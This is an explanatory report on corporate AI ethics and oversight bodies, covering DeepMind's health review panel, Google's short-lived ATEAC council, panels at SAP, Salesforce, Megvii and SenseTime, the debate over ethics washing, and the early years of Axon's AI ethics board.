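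Members of the health review panel worked unpaid, as a sign of independence. After a year they thought this was a mistake, because the workload was heavy and people without a tolerant employer found it hard to spare the time. The panel proposed that DeepMind pay members a fee, alongside fixed terms and a more independent way of appointing them. If only well-off people can afford to join, the panel lacks patients who might have the most to say about a hospital.

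The panel had no decision-making power. It could recommend changes and complain publicly if DeepMind ignored them, but it could not stop a project or hold back an app.

### What the panel found in 2017

The panel published its first report on 5 July 2017, two days after the Information Commissioner's ruling, as Digital Health News' *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* noted. The panel had hired Peter Wainman, a data lawyer at Mills & Reeve, and given him the unredacted contracts. Wainman concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor, and found no evidence that it had broken its contracts with the Royal Free or breached patients' confidence.

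ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* contrasted this with the Commissioner's finding that the deal was illegal. Both can be true, because the Commissioner ruled on the hospital's conduct and Wainman had advised on DeepMind's. The panel had no role in reviewing the Royal Free and had not discussed the transfer with it, so its view of its most important subject was seriously incomplete. A reader who saw only the panel's report would have learned that the original agreement lacked clarity and that any legal problem was the hospital's. Powles and Hodson, however, had been asking whether DeepMind should have had the records at all.

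The panel was better at checking DeepMind's own work. It paid a security firm, First Base Technologies, to spend two weeks looking for weaknesses in the Streams app, the servers and the data centre. The firm found 11, ten of them minor and one of medium severity. Usability specialists from the consultancy Hu-Tech tested Streams and found, among other things, that doctors could not work the screen in surgical gloves. They also worried that staff would ignore alerts if the app sent too many.

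### Small repairs and a large unanswered question

DeepMind fixed a fair number of these problems. By June 2018, when the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) published its second report, Streams warned users when they lost their phone signal. DeepMind had also changed the button that asked "Will you see this person?", because a yes or no could be ambiguous. Staff could now choose from three responses, one of which kept the alert in their inbox until they dealt with it. DeepMind made less progress on infection control, which it passed to the hospitals on the grounds that the problem was theirs to solve.

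The panel saw the biggest change in how DeepMind dealt with the public. In 2017 the panel had complained that DeepMind did too little to explain its links with Google. A year later DeepMind had an online group of more than 50 patients and carers, and had held a day-long meeting to discuss its values. The panel was impressed, although it objected that DeepMind paid participants in shopping vouchers, which are least useful to the poorest people. It also found that DeepMind still wasn't explaining its links with Google.

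DeepMind's website promised that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", but the company was going to use Google's cloud computing service for its research on breast scans. The panel didn't think this was dangerous, since many companies use Google's cloud because it is secure, but it asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what "connected" meant.

The panel also asked how DeepMind Health intended to make money. Until then, DeepMind Health had mostly worked for hospitals free of charge. The panel saw no sign of a plan to sell data or use it for advertising, but it worried that hospitals might come to depend on DeepMind and then face high prices. DeepMind replied that it was still working on its business model, according to Computer Weekly.

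The panel drew up 12 principles for judging the company each year, including fair profits, open contracts and support for competition. DeepMind accepted them. But the panel saw that Alphabet might order DeepMind Health to break such commitments, or a new boss might drop them, so it recommended finding a way to make them reliable. In an interview reported in BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018), Huppert said Suleyman's assurances needed to be made binding and public so that they would survive if Suleyman left.

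Bracken had already resigned, in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that he left because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors (directors who don't work for the company), and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Huppert disagreed with Bracken about the panel, arguing that its freedom to speak openly made it more radical than Bracken expected.

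### Google takes over the health work

In November 2018, five months after the panel's warning, DeepMind announced that Streams and the team behind it would move to a new division called Google Health. It gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Many people saw the move as breaking Suleyman's 2016 promise that patient data would never be linked with Google's accounts, products or services. DeepMind answered that Streams could become a Google service without Google using the data for anything else. This reading of the promise was defensible, but the panel had asked DeepMind to clear up roughly this confusion.

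DeepMind said that the panel had suited a British health business but was unlikely to suit a global one. This explains why Google might want different members or a wider remit, but not why the new division should have no outside panel. Google first discussed restructuring the panel but then decided to close it, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, which summarised an April 2019 Wall Street Journal report. Google scrapped its external advisory council on AI that same month.

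Panel members had reportedly questioned how much information they got, whether their recommendations had any force and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. The complaint about information is surprising, because the panel had praised its "almost unfettered access" in its first report. Perhaps access got worse, or members disagreed and the published reports understated the disagreement. Google stopped supporting Streams in 2021.

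### Who could close them down

If Hodson's sources were right, the ethics board had a legal power that few oversight bodies in AI have had, but outsiders could not see who held it or whether they ever used it. The health panel had no power to make decisions, but it published its members' names and outside interests, along with the reports of the experts it hired. This openness led to a confusing button being changed and put pressure on DeepMind to talk to patients.

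The two bodies also differed in their independence from DeepMind. The three founders reportedly sat on the ethics board, so they would have been judging their own laboratory's work. Such a board might protect DeepMind from Google, but would do much less to protect the public from DeepMind. None of the nine people on the health panel worked for DeepMind, but Suleyman had picked all of them and their budget came from his division.

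The health panel elected its chair and set its own agenda, and DeepMind had assured it that the funding would continue, but none of this helped when the division it reviewed moved to Google. DeepMind's founders had foreseen a similar danger for AGI, which is presumably why they wanted a contract. They then spent years asking for a separate legal structure as well, which suggests they didn't think the contract was enough.

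The hospitals had more control over the move to Google Health than the panel did. DeepMind couldn't transfer their contracts without their consent, and in 2019 one of them, Yeovil District Hospital, declined to give it.

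## Google's external advisory council, 2019

On 26 March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) to advise it on applying its AI principles, which it had published the year before while employees were protesting its military work. Google cancelled the council nine days later, before the members had met.

### Project Maven and the AI Principles

In 2017 Google became a subcontractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) recounts that most of Google's staff learned of this only in 2018, when an employee wrote about it on the company's internal network. Executives said the work was defensive, but many employees weren't reassured, because software that recognises objects in drone footage could also make drone strikes deadlier.

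A group of Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to pull out of Maven, a Pentagon AI project, and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". More than 3,100 people had signed when The New York Times published *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, and the total eventually reached nearly 5,000. Managers held three town halls on the ethics of AI. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that the organisers made sure somebody asked about Maven at every weekly company meeting, and that dozens of employees resigned.

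In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published its AI Principles, which ruled out weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and technology likely to cause overall harm (City A.M., *Google chief executive Sundar Pichai sets out AI principles*, 2018). Google has since revised these principles. It kept working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, and Pichai later played down the protest, saying, "We don't run the company by referendum." But most of the activists thought they had won. In November 2018, 20,000 employees walked out over Google's handling of sexual harassment. Google changed its policies after that protest too, so by spring 2019 its staff had good reason to think public pressure worked.

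Google's own staff and executives reviewed projects against the principles. The company had also been planning an outside advisory group since 2018, according to 9to5Google.

### Eight members and a draft policy

Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, presented the council at a conference in San Francisco. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members.

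| Member | Position in March 2019 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Acquisti | Professor, Carnegie Mellon University | Economics of privacy |
| Bubacarr Bah | Senior researcher, African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, South Africa | Applied mathematics |
| Joanna Bryson | Associate professor, University of Bath | AI, psychology and AI ethics |
| William Burns | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Diplomacy |
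| De Kai | Professor, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Language processing and machine translation |
| Luciano Floridi | Professor, University of Oxford | Philosophy and digital ethics |
| Dyan Gibbens | Chief executive, Trumbull | Drones and industrial engineering |
| Kay Coles James | President, Heritage Foundation | Conservative public policy |

The council was to serve for 2019 only and meet four times, starting in April. Its members could advise but had no veto. They would discuss topics including face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to publish a report on the discussions at the end of the year, and Walker said he wanted to see what agenda the members would set, according to Reuters' *Google launches global council to advise on AI and tech ethics* (2019).

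Google had drafted a policy on face recognition and wanted the council to spend a whole day at its first meeting looking for weaknesses in it, according to *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019). Bryson wanted to know whether the policy also covered other ways of learning about people, such as their posture, the sound of their laughter or the way they use a pen. The Google staff she spoke to seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what face recognition could do.

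### From the announcement to the cancellation

Members agreed to serve before they knew who else was on the council. Google eventually emailed them the names, but Bryson was busy and admits she didn't pay much attention to the list.

James and Gibbens drew criticism almost immediately. Around the same time, Pichai met President Trump, who tweeted that they had discussed "political fairness". MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) suggested that Google might have chosen James and Gibbens to appease its critics on the right.

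On 30 March, Acquisti withdrew. He tweeted that he cared about fairness and inclusion in AI but didn't think this was "the right forum" for him to work on them. He wouldn't explain further, so the common assumption that he objected to James is unconfirmed.

On Monday 1 April, a group of employees published an open letter demanding that Google remove James. By mid-afternoon in California, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed. More than 1,600 employees had signed by the end of Tuesday, according to The Verge's *Inside the Google employee backlash against the Heritage Foundation*. The final count, after four days, was nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders (Common Dreams, 2019). Google and its parent company had over 100,000 employees, so about one in 40 signed. The Maven letter had attracted about twice as many.

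Gibbens faced a separate petition, according to Piper in *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*. Google (2019) had described her as a former Air Force officer who managed engineering and logistics for the Global Hawk, a military drone. Her company worked for the energy and defence industries. Employees who had fought Project Maven saw her appointment to a council that would interpret the AI Principles as a step backwards. However, a council asked about military uses of AI might want one member who knew how the military used drones. Gibbens had also started a foundation for digital ethics, but this got much less attention.

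Bryson tried to defend the council on Twitter. When somebody questioned James's appointment, she answered, "Believe it or not, I know worse about one of the other people." She didn't say whom she meant.

On Thursday 4 April, Google told Vox, a news site, that it was ending the council. *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* (Bergen, 2019) quoted Google's statement that the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment and that the company was going "back to the drawing board". Google had not removed James or Gibbens before it closed the council.

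### The case against James and the case for her

Gizmodo reprinted the employees' letter in full. The employees called James "anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and linked to her public statements. These included her opposition to the Equality Act, a bill to prohibit discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*).

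The signatories also made an argument specific to AI. Some systems fail to recognise transgender people or women of colour, they pointed out, and governments can use AI to profile immigrants. They thought council seats should go to representatives of the groups most likely to suffer from such failures. They wrote that James was "committed to trans erasure" and that by appointing her, Google implied that her views were valid and deserved a place in its decisions. One of the letter's drafters told MIT Technology Review that the objection was to James as "a reactionary who denies trans people exist", not to having a conservative on the council.

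James (2019) rejected this description in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*. She wrote that she accepted "every member of the human family" unconditionally, and that the other council members could have asked her how this fit with her policies. The hostility of Google's employees reminded her of 1961, when she was one of about two dozen Black children who integrated a white school in Richmond, Virginia. She was 12, and other pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs.

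Her main argument for having a seat was that Google controls much of the information that Americans see, including conservatives who suspect it of burying their views. There was no proof that it did so, according to Bloomberg's *Google AI Ethics Council Is Falling Apart After a Week*. A council made up only of people whom Google's staff found agreeable would have had trouble convincing those conservatives that their suspicion was wrong.

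Some employees defended the appointment too, either because they wanted more views in the discussion or because they thought it was clever politics. Bryson, who describes herself as a liberal, thought political diversity made sense. She had challenged Google about its associations before and recalled being told that it needed diversity to convince society broadly, including Republicans.

These arguments are stronger for including a conservative on the council than for including James in particular. She had long experience in government but no evident background in technology, and her organisation was campaigning on issues that mattered personally to many Google employees. Google could have looked for a conservative who knew more about AI and whom fewer employees opposed. But a little-known professor with moderate views might have done less to persuade Republicans that Google was listening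 to them.

### What Bryson thought was lost

Bryson argued that people had mistaken the council for an ethics board. Google had never meant it to control executives or to consist of ethicists. She reported that Google had looked for people who knew things its staff didn't, would criticise it bluntly, and could listen and change their minds. Once the row began, she spoke to every member she didn't know, or to somebody in their field, and concluded that Google had got the group it wanted. She thought they might have reached a consensus on face recognition. In her view, everybody would be less safe without the meeting, including the disadvantaged people whose interests the protesters had cited.

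Her account is the most detailed from a member, but nobody can check its central claim. The council never discussed the policy, and Google could have ignored its recommendations. A modest version of the claim is still plausible, since eight knowledgeable outsiders with a whole day to review a draft would probably have found something to fix, as DeepMind's health panel did with the Streams app.

In 2024 Bryson added a note about two of her colleagues. Burns was running the CIA. James had left Heritage after criticism from conservatives and Trump allies, and her successor saw the organisation's role as "institutionalizing Trumpism".

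### Why it collapsed

The choice of members most directly explains the council's collapse. Most of the public anger was about who sat on it, and without James it would quite likely have met in April. Google made matters worse by announcing the names without saying how it had picked them. Irina Raicu, who ran the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, made this point in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, which collected the views of about a dozen experts. Bryson's list of criteria might have helped if Google had published it on the first day, but people had already drawn their own conclusions by the time she wrote about it.

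Before Google closed the council, The Verge pointed out that keeping James would prolong the staff revolt, but dropping her would anger conservatives who already distrusted the company. Closing the council instead of replacing one or two members spared Google from having to choose publicly between its staff and conservatives. After the closure, James accused Google of giving in to a "rage mob".

Several experts blamed the council's lack of power. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, thought such a body must be able to reject projects. O'Brien and Lerman, in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, quoted the researcher Ben Wagner, who saw the council as part of a trend towards ethics washing. Raicu doubted that four meetings a year could change the direction of research.

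These are good reasons to expect little from the council, but they don't explain why it ended so quickly. The employees who signed the letter didn't ask for the council to have a veto, and they would presumably have been more alarmed if James had held one. DeepMind's health panel had no binding power either, and it lasted for more than two years. The council's lack of power probably did make it easier to abandon, since no product needed its approval.

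Google's failure to consult its staff may have mattered more. Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google engineer who signed the letter, told Fortune that employees had been asking the company to involve them and marginalised people in its discussions of AI, but that it had done the opposite. In Google's latest annual survey, 74% of respondents had confidence in Pichai and his managers, down 18 percentage points from the year before. If managers had shown the proposed names to some of the Maven protesters, they would have quickly learned that employees would object to James.

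Google seems to have wanted a prominent conservative on the council, and many employees would have objected to James whenever they heard about her, so knowing about their objections in advance wouldn't have solved the problem. Consulting employees could still have given Google time to choose someone else or prepare a defence of its choice. Most likely, the provocative appointment set off the protest, and it spread so fast because employees had learned how to organise one during the Maven protests.

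### What Google did next

Google promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions". Its internal reviews continued, and a council of senior executives decided cases that affected several products, according to Google's *AI Principles review process*.

Later in April, Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google and had signed the letter, publicly accused the company of retaliation. She wrote that after the council closed, she was told that to stay at Google she would have to give up her AI ethics work, both there and at the AI Now Institute, which she had co-founded. Google denied retaliating against anyone.

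In February 2021, after months of turmoil in its AI ethics team, Google put its responsible AI groups under one executive, Marian Croak (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). Croak was a vice president of engineering, so the change did not bring in outsiders.

It is harder to establish whether Google has convened a comparable outside council since. The 2025 comparison of developers' safety policies found no clear outside oversight body at Google, but an advisory council like ATEAC, which would have had no formal role in releasing models, might not appear in a safety policy.

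## Corporate AI ethics panels of 2018–2020 and the charge of ethics washing

Google was one of several companies that recruited outsiders to advise on AI ethics between 2018 and 2020. Most of the other companies' panels got much less attention than Google's and lasted longer. Critics suspected that all these companies were ethics washing, mainly to avoid government regulation.

### Palantir, SAP and Salesforce

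| Company | Set up | Outside members | Task | Known effect on a product | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | 2012 | Privacy specialists | Advise on privacy and civil liberties | None known | Unclear |
| SAP | September 2018 | Five at launch | Help put SAP's AI principles into practice | None known | Unclear |
| Salesforce | 2018 | Academics and others, alongside staff | Guide the company's ethics office | None clearly due to the council | Still listed |
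| Megvii | July 2019 | Some, alongside staff | Review ethical issues and brief the directors | None known | Unclear |
| SenseTime | January 2020 | Two academics, alongside four managers | Set ethics policy and review products | Review required before release, but no refusals reported | Still listed |

Palantir sells data-analysis software to police forces and intelligence agencies. Its Council of Advisors on Privacy and Civil Liberties, which included specialists such as Chris Hoofnagle of the University of California, Berkeley, could only give advice. The council didn't keep Palantir away from contentious work, such as the case-management system it built from 2014 for America's immigration enforcement agency. Some Palantir staff later protested against the system. Outsiders don't know what the council said about it.

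SAP, a German business software company, announced its external panel six months before Google announced its council. TDWI's *SAP Creates Ethics Advisory Panel for AI* (2018) listed the first members, who included Peter Dabrock, a theologian who works on ethics, and Henning Kagermann, who chaired the trustees of acatech, Germany's academy of engineering. Kagermann had been SAP's chief executive until 2009, so he was not fully an outsider.

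The panel's influence was limited from the start. Nine senior SAP leaders had written the company's AI principles, according to IT Supply Chain's *SAP’s Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The panel and a committee of SAP executives were jointly responsible for making sure SAP adopted them (Inside SAP's *SAP creates AI guidelines, appoints expert panel*). SAP has since put its AI under a Global AI Ethics Policy, based partly on UNESCO's recommendations. It's unclear whether the panel still meets.

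In June 2018, more than 650 employees of Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, asked its chief executive, Marc Benioff, to reconsider a contract with US Customs and Border Protection. After this protest, Salesforce kept the contract and created an Office of Ethical and Humane Use. In its first few months, the office formed an advisory council of frontline staff, executives, academics, industry experts and what Salesforce calls "society leaders".

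Paula Goldman sat on Salesforce's advisory council before the company hired her as an executive, starting in January 2019. Hiring a useful adviser is reasonable, but the other advisers might have noticed that advice the company likes can lead to a job. That spring, Salesforce barred customers from using its software to sell certain semi-automatic guns. The ban was a real restriction on a product, and some customers stood to lose business, but the council's role in the decision is unclear. In 2026 Salesforce still listed an Ethical Use Advisory Council among its governance bodies.

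### Megvii and SenseTime

Megvii and SenseTime, two Chinese companies best known for face recognition, had more urgent reasons to look responsible. Both wanted to sell shares to international investors while facing accusations that their technology helped the Chinese government watch Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

In July 2019 Megvii (2019) published six principles, including a promise not to weaponise its technology. Its chief executive, Yin Qi, later said the company had set up its AI governance committee the same month. He said the business needed it because companies could be ruined if they didn't defuse the "time bombs" where AI collides with ethics and law (Xinmin Weekly (2020)). The committee had external members, according to Quartz, and Megvii also made its customers promise not to use its products to violate human rights. The South China Morning Post reported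 that the committee would brief the board on its decisions and recommendations. A later page on Megvii's website, *Responsible AI*, describes the company's approach in three sentences and doesn't mention a committee.

SenseTime's committee is the best documented of the five. The United States put SenseTime on a trade blacklist in October 2019, and the company responded that it was "actively developing" a code of ethics (Fortune (2021)). It set up the committee three months later. By November 2021 the committee had four senior managers and two academics as members (SenseTime (2021)). New outside members must be nominated by the board or by at least two of the inside members, according to SenseTime's *AI Ethics and Governance*.

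The committee has a role in product development, which the other panels don't seem to have had. SenseTime's ethics handbook, *商汤科技AI伦理与治理* (2025), describes the procedure. A team that wants to build a product fills in a questionnaire, and ethics staff grade the product from E0 (no risk) to E4 (prohibited). The team must change or abandon an E4 design. Products graded E1 to E3 go through another review before release, and the ethics staff can send them back for changes. After launch, the staff check on every E3 product and some E2 products.

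As described, the system is strong, but the handbook lists no product that SenseTime refused to build or release. SenseTime's *Sustainability Report 2024* records that an outside auditor examined the ethics reviews in 2024, but the company's summary gives neither the findings nor the number of refusals. SenseTime plans to publish reports on its reviews in 2026–2027.

SenseTime also has close ties to the academics who might judge it. Xue Lan, who runs an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, was on the steering committee for SenseTime's 2022 ethics report. He is now an independent director of the company and chairs its corporate governance committee (SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025*). SenseTime has also been a vice-chair of a development committee at Xue's institute since 2021. These ties show how hard it can be to find an expert on AI governance who has no connection to AI companies,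 though they don't prove that Xue goes easy on SenseTime.

### The argument in four steps

Ben Wagner, who studies technology and human rights, gave the critics their best-known text in 2018, a short chapter called *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. He worried that ethics had become the soft option, vague enough for companies to adopt by themselves in place of laws that somebody could enforce. The full argument goes roughly like this:

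1. AI companies fear regulation.
2. Ethics bodies are cheap, and companies can control them.
3. Having an ethics body makes a company look trustworthy.
4. Lawmakers therefore hold back.

A company could want to put off regulation and fail at it, so each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, wrote in The Intercept in December 2019 that the talk of "ethical AI" there had served a Silicon Valley campaign to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. This is one insider's view of one laboratory.

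One objection to the charge of ethics washing is that companies sometimes ask for regulation. Microsoft called for a law on face recognition in 2018. Washington state passed one in March 2020, sponsored by Joe Nguyen, a state senator who also worked for Microsoft. The American Civil Liberties Union's local branch opposed the law as too weak. This suggests that companies fear strict rules but can welcome mild ones, which complicates the argument slightly but doesn't refute it.

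It is harder to accuse SenseTime of using its ethics committee to escape government control, because the company says it formed the committee partly in response to national policy. SenseTime's *商汤科技AI伦理与治理前沿实践* (2022) explains that China had just created a national committee on the ethics of science and technology.

Ethics bodies can be cheap to run and leave companies with plenty of control. DeepMind's health panel cost less than £60,000 in its first year. Google could close its council at short notice, and managers outnumber outsiders two to one on SenseTime's ethics body.

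Appointing outsiders to an ethics panel can hurt a company's reputation, because the company can't fully control what they say or what others say about them. Google's council led to a staff revolt and a week of bad publicity. Most members of Axon's ethics board resigned publicly in 2022 over a plan for armed drones. A company that only wanted to look ethical would be safer publishing principles and appointing nobody, or relying on a committee of its own staff, as Microsoft and IBM did. Companies that invite outsiders presumably want their advice, or think the outsiders' good name is worth the risk.

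### Whether a panel buys credibility

Companies do get praise for their ethics programmes. The World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022) includes a case study of Salesforce's programme, following earlier ones on Microsoft and IBM. The Forum calls the series a "treasure trove of experience". SenseTime's handbook has two pages of photographs of the company's awards, including one from the Chinese edition of Harvard Business Review for its approach to AI ethics.

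Companies can also gain credibility by funding the people who study them. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla made this case in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a committee to fund research on smoking and health. The committee let them look concerned while insisting that the science was unsettled, and it helped them find scientists who might defend them. The Abdallas also examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

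This finding is less damning than it sounds, because technology companies fund a large share of all computer science, including work unrelated to ethics. The Abdallas counted who had received money but did not test whether it changed anyone's conclusions. They could reply that the influence needn't be conscious or change any particular result, since a researcher who hopes for another grant may just choose a different subject.

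Later research suggests that companies and universities choose different subjects. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, examined 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI. It found that leading AI companies increasingly studied how to align and test models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear once people are using them, such as bias. This fits the Abdallas' worry, but there is also an innocent explanation, which is that companies are good at testing models before release because they have the models, and university researchers mostly don't.

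Megvii is the best evidence that companies can struggle to gain credibility through ethics measures. When it applied to list its shares in Hong Kong in August 2019, it had an ethics committee, a whistle-blowing procedure and a set of principles. Fortune (2019) connected these directly to worries about the company's reputation. The United States blacklisted Megvii anyway that October. Megvii then sent the stock exchange a 600-page document arguing that projects in Xinjiang had brought in only 1% of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019. The exchange's listing committee still wasn't convinced, and Megvii eventually dropped its bid (Fortune, 2021). SenseTime listed in Hong Kong in December 2021, after a delay caused by a US ban on Americans investing in it.

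An ethics panel probably helps a company most with people who already tend to trust it and have no reason to look closely. It is much less useful against a specific accusation, such as helping to persecute a minority, because people then want to know what the company sold and to whom.

### Whether lawmakers hold back

The most influential account of ethics washing in lawmaking came from Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and one of 52 experts whom the European Commission had asked to write ethics guidelines on AI. In April 2019, on the day the guidelines came out, he published an article in *Der Tagesspiegel* called "Ethics washing made in Europe". He counted four ethicists in the group, which had many more members from industry.

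Metzinger's task was to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After months of discussion, his proposals included autonomous weapons that kill people and government systems that score citizens on their behaviour. The group's chair, a former president of Nokia, asked whether the word "non-negotiable" could be removed. Other members then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and the published guidelines used "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger concluded that industry was promoting ethical debate to delay effective laws. He also thought the guidelines were the best in the world so far, a point that people who cite his article tend to omit.

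Later events complicate this argument. In June 2019 the same expert group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and a ban on harmful social scoring took effect in February 2025. The Act doesn't cover military systems, so Metzinger got roughly one of his two red lines. Any companies that hoped ethics guidelines would spare them a law were disappointed. The guidelines may still have gained them time, since nobody knows how soon the Commission would have proposed the Act without them.

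China's government went further and made ethics committees compulsory for organisations working on AI if their research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The requirement is in the Ministry of Science and Technology's trial rules on ethics review, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023). The rules took effect that December, according to *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (顾, 尤 and colleagues, 2023), which was written for companies that might need a committee.

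A later Chinese draft applied specifically to AI and let organisations hire an outside committee instead of forming their own. According to *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these committees were to confirm that the technology endangered neither human lives nor the social order led by the Communist Party. A committee charged with protecting that social order could be very strict with companies and still do nothing for a Uyghur under police surveillance. China released a final trial version in April 2026.

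The United States fits the argument better, since its federal government still relies heavily on companies' voluntary promises. But Congress had spent years failing to pass a general privacy law before anyone set up an AI ethics panel, so it's hard to blame the panels for that failure. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 advocacy and ten influence over academics. An ethics panel might help a little with any of these, but a company with good lobbyists can influence policy without one.

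This last step is therefore the weakest part of the argument, but critics can drop it and still have a serious complaint. A company that uses a panel to look responsible and changes nothing is misleading its customers and staff, even if no lawmaker notices.

### Ethics bashing and small improvements

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti argued that critics had mistakenly equated ethics with whatever companies did in its name, and so dismissed moral philosophy as a distraction from law and politics. But anyone who says that a company shouldn't sell face recognition to the police, or that Parliament should ban it, is already making a moral claim. Reasoning carefully about such claims helps in deciding what the law should be.

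Bietti agreed that companies misuse ethics, so her argument does not defend the panels, but it does undermine the idea that ethics and regulation are rivals. Metzinger, for example, was a philosopher who wanted his red lines to become law.

A more practical reply is that weak bodies sometimes improve products. DeepMind changed a confusing button in its hospital app because of its health panel, and in 2019 Axon agreed to keep face recognition off its police body cameras after its ethics board advised against it. Critics can answer that small improvements make a display of ethics convincing, and that a company will readily fix a button to protect a contract. That may be true of the button, but Axon gave up, at least for a while, a feature it could have sold, so a purely advisory body can matter.

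### Telling ethics washing from honest weakness

An advisory panel with no power could be a sham or a sincere first attempt by a company that isn't ready to give power away, and the two look much the same when the panel is announced. Wagner proposed some tests, including whether outsiders take part early and regularly, whether someone independent oversees the process, and whether the company explains its decisions. He also wanted companies to state what happens when their ethical commitments conflict with the law. Most of these tests concern how a company designs its ethics process, which is easier to fake than its later behaviour.

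Published advice is the easiest thing to check, because anyone can compare it with what the company did. DeepMind's health panel passes this test easily, because it followed up in its second report on the complaints in its first. A company may have good reasons to keep some advice confidential, such as an unfixed security flaw, but these seldom apply to everything a panel says in a year.

Recorded refusals are stronger evidence, because turning down a product usually costs money. SenseTime could publish how many products its staff graded E4, how many they sent back before release and what happened to each, without naming any customer. A low number wouldn't prove that the reviews were a sham, since engineers who know the rules may not propose something the committee would reject. A company could also inflate the number with ideas it never meant to build. Short descriptions of the refused products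 would make both possibilities easier to judge.

Comparing a company's lobbying with its principles can also help reveal ethics washing. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits for such models, arguing that rules of this kind should come from the federal government. This position is coherent but would be more persuasive if the company had pushed equally hard for a federal law. Companies can also leave unpopular lobbying to trade associations, so a clean record in a company's own name doesn't prove that it has kept to its principles.

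In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to measure the gap between companies' promises and their conduct. They scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping eight commitments made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. The average score was slightly above half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model.

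These scores suggest that voluntary promises are not all for show, but that companies can't simply be trusted to keep them. Scores varied widely between companies, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, a year after it had opposed the California bill. The scores also depend on disclosure. A company that guards its models well but says nothing about it gets zero, which probably partly explains why the security scores were so low.

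## Axon's AI ethics board, 2018–2022, and what replaced it

Axon makes the Taser, a weapon that fires barbed probes and uses electricity to make a person's muscles contract. It also sells police body cameras and software for storing the footage. In early 2022 it counted about 17,000 of America's roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies as clients, as Dastin and Dave reported in *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). Axon set up an AI ethics board in 2018, and the board visibly affected what the company sold for four years, until most of its members resigned over a plan to put armed drones in schools.

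### A board of critics

Barry Friedman, a New York University law professor who later chaired the board, recalled in The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* that Axon knew it worked in a "fraught" area and wanted independent guidance. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, said the board was meant to bring people sceptical of the police into a company that makes tools for police.

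In April 2018 more than 40 civil rights groups wrote to Axon's new AI ethics board. They argued that using face recognition on live body-camera video was always unethical, and that the board would have no legitimacy unless it put people from heavily policed neighbourhoods at the centre of its work. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice campaigners whom Axon had invited declined to join, some because they would have had to sign a confidentiality agreement. The board reprinted the letter in its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) and admitted that its membership was not as diverse as it should be.

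Axon picked the first members after consulting some of them about the others. Existing members had to approve new ones. By June 2019 the board had 11 members, including computer scientists, lawyers and people who had worked in law enforcement. With two full meetings a year, a member could earn $15,000, though some gave the money away or refused it. The confidentiality agreement covered products in development, but members could discuss a product freely once Axon had made it public.

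Axon also gave $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University that Friedman directs, to help pay for drafting the board's agendas and reports. This made the board less dependent on Axon's staff, but it also meant that Axon was funding a board member's organisation.

The board could only advise, but Axon promised in writing to let it discuss the pros and cons of any police technology the company was considering that carried substantial ethical risks. Axon also promised to consult the board before launching any product that raised ethical concerns. In 2019 the members called Axon "fastidious" about keeping its commitments. In early meetings, Axon's staff spent so much time presenting product ideas that members had little time to talk to each other, so the company started sending them short videos in advance.

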